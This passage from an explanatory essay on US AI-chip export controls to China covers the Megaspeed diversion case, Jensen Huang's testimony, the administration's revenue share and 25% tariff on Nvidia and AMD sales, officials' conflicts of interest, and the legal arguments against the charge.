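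The MATCH Act would expand the controls on machines again by banning exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, which SMIC depends on. It sets a 150-day deadline for allied governments, on the assumption that the Netherlands and Japan won't go that far unprompted. Both countries would bear much of the cost of a decision made in Washington, because the most valuable sales at stake belong to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) objects that the bill, like the laws before it, would strengthen China's commitment to making its own equipment. McGuire would reply that chipmaking machines are among the most complicated on earth, and so will be the last thing China manages to copy.

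Washington has also made its request harder to defend. In August 2025, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in exchange for a share of the revenue, a Lawfare podcast discussed how the deal might harm the coalition behind the controls. The Dutch government can reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers for security when the United States has been willing to license American chips for the same market.

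### Megaspeed

The third complaint about the controls is that they leak. The Cato Institute's 2022 post called evasion of unilateral sanctions common, and Lincicome wants security rules without loopholes. In November and December 2026 the debate turned to one case.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips, and federal investigators are examining whether it diverted any of them to China. McGuire (2026) describes the case in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department barred sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. A new Singapore company had taken ownership of Megaspeed only four days before the certification. Megaspeed had no customers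 and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then committed to become its main customer, and lenders provided billions. Suppliers needed no licence to ship to Megaspeed because it was Singaporean on paper.

The first failure was that the nationality test relied on where a company was registered and gave too little weight to who was behind it. The second was that Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia's chips from Nvidia's other customers after Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. According to McGuire, one possible source was the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The rules did not forbid sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

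Huang's account changed during the week of his testimony. On 1 December he told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". His statement for the Senate two days later was narrower: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version. Huang added that he had seen reports raising further questions and wanted to find out the truth. He told senators he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China, and that he couldn't answer for the companies his customers sold to. Senators also questioned him about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

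The government's part is unclear too. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company about Megaspeed. Elizabeth Warren said at the Senate hearing that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

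### Two lessons from one case

A sceptic can take Megaspeed as proof that the government cannot enforce broad controls. BIS has to track millions of small, valuable chips through dozens of countries, and it relies on sellers who profit from each sale to check the buyers. Each leak then leads to a wider rule. The November 2026 rule, for example, added five countries and chips that serve Chinese customers from abroad. Tang and Tran show that a similar expansion could happen in cloud computing, where regulators may have to lower the thresholds for examining customers to catch evasion. Providers would then have to collect more data on academics and start-ups who have done nothing wrong. Lind and Mastanduno's warning about expanding control regimes applies here as much as it does to allies.

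The Washington Times piece argues that selling chips directly to China carries less risk than leaving the trade to smugglers. But chips sold legally there are not much easier to police. Tang and Tran call it "structurally very difficult" to verify how a buyer in China uses a chip, because companies can pass chips on after import and the line between civilian and military research is blurred.

The opposite lesson has more support in Washington. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" and want Congress to act. McGuire considers Megaspeed a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. He welcomes the November rule on remote access, which also restored restrictions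 meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. That gap mattered because, according to McGuire, TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's Ascend chips and they reached China illegally, so some of what looks like Chinese production was really diverted from TSMC.

Some enforcement measures would not broaden the controls. The Chip Security Act's location checks would apply only to chips already under control, which the Asia Society article describes as raising the fence without enlarging the yard. According to Tang and Tran, existing methods can locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles. That is too imprecise near a border but enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. Such checks are compatible with Lincicome's preference for a short list, and might let officials drop licence requirements for countries that face them only because of the risk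 of diversion. They would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips would be in their declared location.

Which lesson carries more weight depends partly on how many smuggled chips reached China, a number nobody has made public. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire found his answers evasive. If some tens of thousands reached China, the controls mostly held, since Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, was making 200,000 to 300,000 weaker chips a year. If several hundred thousand did, smugglers had supplied China with more compute than Huawei had.

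## Why does he oppose the government taking a share of Nvidia's and AMD's China sales?

Chips also reach China legally, under licence, and since August 2025 the Trump administration has tried to take a share of those sales. Lincicome objects that a government can't be trusted to judge the security risk of a sale if it earns a percentage of the price.

### From a 15% share to a 25% tariff

The arrangement began with Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, two chips the administration had blocked in April 2025. According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Trump and Jensen Huang agreed on 6 August that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The Commerce Department approved the export licences two days later. AMD agreed to the same share for the MI308. Trump told reporters on 11 August that he had first asked for 20%.

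Nvidia never paid the 15%. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators under oath in December 2026 that the company had shipped very little and "didn't pay any 15 percent" on it, because no statute or regulation supported the demand (Gooding, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Teter was speaking only for Nvidia, so his testimony doesn't show whether AMD paid.

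When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 in China in December 2025, he raised the government's share to 25%. Huang testified that Trump had started at 50%. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, reports that Huang suggested 15% and accepted 25% when Trump chose that figure.

This time the administration gave its demand a legal form when Trump signed a proclamation on 14 January 2026 that imposes the 25% as an import tariff. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, explains the mechanism in a Lawfare article, *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the licence conditions require Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States for independent testing before sending them to China, so the importer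 owes the tariff when they enter the country. Chips for data centres, research, public bodies and nearly every other use in the United States are exempt, so the tariff falls almost entirely on chips bound for China. An importer would owe $25 million on $100 million of H200s for a Chinese customer and nothing on the same shipment for a data centre in Texas.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attended Teter's interview. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), a newsletter article based on Meeks's account, reports that the administration devised the tariff after Teter warned that a direct payment lacked a legal basis. In his November 2026 column, Lincicome likewise describes the tariff as a creative way to "skirt a constitutional ban on export taxes".

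### A commission on the licence

Lincicome's main objection in the column, *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*, is that the officials who judge how risky a sale is should have no power "to collect a commission on it". This objection would apply even if the tariff were legal.

The H200 rules require case-by-case review, which leaves officials considerable room for judgement, and a commission could bias their decisions. Suppose a Chinese company orders $1 billion of H200s and officials can't tell whether the army will get to use them. The government receives about $250 million if they approve the licence and nothing if they refuse it. That gives the government a reason to resolve the doubt in the company's favour, even though the payment doesn't make the sale any safer. This incentive grows with the size of the order, although larger orders would usually be more worrying.

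Lincicome says it is hard to know whether the money changed any decision. The officials who review licences have little to gain personally, since tariff revenue goes to the Treasury and not to BIS. His argument applies better to the president, who bargained over the percentage himself. Teter testified that Trump had been "casting around", asking what a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would do to Nvidia's business. Those questions were about how much the company could bear, though Trump may have discussed security in other meetings.

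Officials' own investments are a separate problem, which Lincicome thinks the press had covered much more thoroughly. Citing various reports, he writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family and former investment firm were heavily invested in Nvidia and in Southeast Asian data centres that use its chips. Lutnick had intervened in favour of exporting the chips, which other officials opposed. According to Lincicome, Trump bought Nvidia stock a week before his administration loosened the rules on the H200, and his holding may have exceeded $60 million by the end of August 2026. Lincicome says it "remains to be seen" whether these facts are connected.

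CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia also lobbied the government directly, with Teter speaking to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that in November 2026 the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with the company.

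Ethics rules could address officials' private investments by requiring them to sell their shares or stay out of decisions about Nvidia. Those rules would not apply to the commission, which is government policy and would give even an official with no shares a reason to approve the sale.

### How much the government has collected

Lincicome estimates the tariff brought in as much as $333 million through September 2026. He compared federal estimates of the duties importers paid on the relevant chips with US re-exports of the same products to China, Hong Kong and Macau. The two should roughly match because nearly all chips for domestic use are exempt. He calls the revenue "neither chump change nor a fiscal gamechanger".

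At a rate of 25%, $333 million implies chips worth about $1.3 billion when they entered the United States, though Chinese customers may have paid more. That figure is plausible given Nvidia's own accounts. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August. In the following quarter, 1% of Nvidia's total revenue would be roughly $1 billion.

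Forecasters had expected much more from the 15% share. In August 2025, HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip* estimated that the government would receive $3.45 billion if Nvidia sold 1.5 million H20s for $23 billion. Trivium China's *US to take 15% of chip sales to China* (2025) cited a Bloomberg estimate of about $1 billion a quarter from both companies. A Wall Street research firm cited by the Tax Policy Center expected about $2 billion in total. These forecasts show how much money the administration could have thought was at stake when it made the deal, but they don't test Lincicome's estimate because they concern weaker chips, a lower rate and an earlier period.

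Revenue fell short mainly because few chips went to China. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that Beijing responded to the August deal by banning China's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Chinese officials also blocked the H200 at first and later let in small quantities. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies. HotHardware's figures imply that an H20 costs about $15,000. If an H200 costs at least that much, $1.3 billion would buy fewer than 90,000, or about 15% of the number licensed.

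Defenders of the arrangement can point to the small receipts and say that nobody would risk national security for $333 million. Critics can answer that officials approved those 580,000 chips before they knew how few China would take, and would have collected several times as much if Beijing had let its companies buy them all.

### From commissions to shareholdings

Lincicome sees the same conflict of interest in the government's purchases of company shares. In an early post for the Cato Institute, he listed a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the government a veto over some of the company's decisions, and direct stakes in a dozen other companies. Cato's count, which he uses, had reached 31 deals by August 2026 and 41 by November. The Commerce Department had started 27 of those 41.

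The department that licenses chip exports is therefore also the government's most active investor. The government is Intel's largest shareholder, with about 10%, and according to Dong, the 25% arrangement was to cover Intel's chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's. The government would then be judging Intel's applications to sell AI chips in China while owning part of the company and collecting a quarter of the value of each chip sold.

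Lincicome first linked the two policies in August 2025, a few days after the government announced the Intel stake. In a newsletter republished by the Cato Institute, he listed the cut of Nvidia's and AMD's sales among the administration's "strong-arm moves", along with the US Steel golden share and Trump's pressure on Apple. He also warned that officials might withhold export licences or tariff exemptions from other companies until they did business with Intel. He was mainly worried then about the government bullying companies, but by November 2026, when he wrote that "influence runs both ways", he was at least as worried about the government favouring them.

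The best evidence that government ownership changes business decisions comes from US Steel. In *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (Lincicome, 2026), a Washington Post column, he describes how the administration used its golden share to stop the company from shutting down production at an old plant in Illinois. Some of his other examples are weaker. Intel received a one-year waiver from a federal ban on foreign-made factory robots after the government bought its shares, but he notes that other companies received waivers too. He accepts that such cases "aren't necessarily improper or corrupt" but argues that they will arouse suspicion anyway.

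Intel's share price rose more than sixfold in the ten months after the government stepped in, which defenders of the stakes can point to. Lincicome replies that taxpayers gain only if the government sells its shares, and that private investors would probably sell theirs when it did. The shares also fell by almost 40% between June and August 2026. Cato calculated that Intel was worth $268 billion more than it would have been if its shares had only kept pace with the chip industry over the year. Lincicome attributes a good part of that difference to politics, though he concedes that some of it reflects Intel's own recovery.

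The government could take a stake in Nvidia next. Cameron reports that Trump said in December 2026 that he had considered it. A stake would give the government an interest in everything Nvidia sells in China, including chips that aren't subject to a tariff.

Lincicome wants the government to end the Nvidia and AMD arrangements, give up the golden share and sell its other stakes. In August he asked Congress to set firm terms for selling those stakes, and he criticised a provision in the defence bill that would authorise the Pentagon to buy more. He also wants tighter limits on what senior officials, their families and their former firms may invest in, and more disclosure of the investments that remain legal. These changes would not settle whether China should be able to buy the H200. Trump presented the payment as a condition of allowing the sales, so a president who lost the payment might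 well stop the sales too.

### The legal case

The Constitution's Export Clause says, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Ilya Somin, a law professor who writes for the Cato Institute, argued that the 15% deal was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters a fee for a service, such as the use of a port, but Somin found no such service here. He also rejected a defence that Lincicome's co-author Clark Packard had raised. In *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), the court let the government tax income from exports, but only under a general tax that treats all income alike, whereas the 15% applied to two companies' sales of particular chips to one country.

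Somin didn't think the companies' consent made any difference. If the president could impose a forbidden tax by offering something in return, he could also charge people extra for police protection.

The problem with this argument is that TSMC probably made both Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in Taiwan, according to the Cato Institute's August 2025 blog post. If the chips went from there to China, they were not "exported from any State", and the constitutional case would be weaker. The post therefore relied more on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls, which forbids BIS to charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. That ban applies wherever the chips are made, and Teter cited it too.

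The January tariff strengthened the administration's answer to the fee ban but exposed it to a challenge under the Export Clause. The administration can now say that BIS charges nothing for the licence, because customs officers collect the money when the chips arrive. However, the chips have to enter the United States for the tariff to apply, and they then leave for China, which makes them exports from a state in the ordinary sense.

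Dong thinks the tariff fails on both counts, since courts look at what a tax does in practice and importers pay this one only on chips headed to China. She also doubts that Trump had the power to impose it. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The proclamation cites American dependence on foreign chips as the threat, yet it exempts almost all the foreign chips that Americans use, which is hard to explain as a measure to reduce imports. Huang called the 25% a "licensing fee for inspecting the technology", according to BigGo Finance. An inspection fee might escape the Export Clause if it matched the cost of the inspection, but a 25% charge rises with the price of the chips instead. The 2018 law also forbids charging a licensing fee.

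Somebody still has to sue, and a plaintiff must show that the arrangement harmed it. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious candidates, but Somin thought they had accepted the deal to avoid losing the Chinese market again, and perhaps from fear of retribution. Dong, who wants someone to bring a case, suggests several others:

- Rival chip sellers, cloud providers and AI companies could argue that the licences helped their competitors.
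- American customers could argue that Chinese demand raised prices or delayed their orders.
- States such as California could argue that the charge cuts Nvidia's taxable income, and so their revenue.

The choice of plaintiff would affect the result. A competitor would be challenging the licences, so if it won, a court might cancel the sales along with the payment. A state suing over lost tax revenue would be asking the court to end only the payment, which is much closer to what Lincicome wants.

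### The administration's defence and its critics on both sides

Trump defended the August deal by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had something like it under another name, as OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) reported. Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best" product and said the administration wanted Chinese companies to keep relying on American technology. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, saw no security concern and hoped to repeat the deal in other industries. "Now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" he asked in an interview quoted by Fortune.

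Lutnick's argument for selling the chips is serious, and many people who dislike the payment accept it. But a charge on the chips works against that argument. The Tax Policy Center points out that an export tax makes American chips more expensive in China and gives Chinese companies another reason to develop their own. Trump's argument doesn't apply to the H200, which was the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell to China.

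Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, defended the deal better than the officials did, though he also said it had "the smell of a governmental shakedown". He told Fortune that a ban works like a tax of "infinity percent", so a 15% charge restricts trade less than the ban it replaced. This argument is awkward for a free trader such as Lincicome, who should prefer H200 sales with a 25% tariff to no H200 sales at all if he considers only the volume of trade. He bases his objection instead on what the payment does to the government's judgement.

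People who wanted strict controls attacked the deal because it allowed the chips to be sold to China. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Liza Tobin warned that the sales would undermine American security, according to the Hoover Institution's *Should China Get Nvidia Chips?* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that export controls "aren't bargaining chips". Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told SupplyChainBrain that the deal risked "invalidating the national security rationale" for the remaining controls, since waiving a security rule for money gives people reason to doubt that the rule was needed.

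Critics of broad controls objected to the government taking a share of the sales. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, was open to revising the controls but not to trading them for a share of Nvidia's revenue. Officials had blocked the H20 in April 2025, saying it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In its August 2025 post, Cato asked what had become of that danger.

Somin explains why the two camps could agree. If the chips are dangerous, a 15% charge won't protect anyone, because China's government will gladly pay it for a military advantage. If they are harmless, the government has no security reason to restrict them and is using an imaginary threat to raise money. The charge makes sense only if the danger is small enough for a payment to outweigh it, and neither Trump, Lutnick nor Bessent made that case. Without the charge, the critics would soon disagree again,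 with Pottinger and Tobin asking for a ban and Cato for fewer controls.
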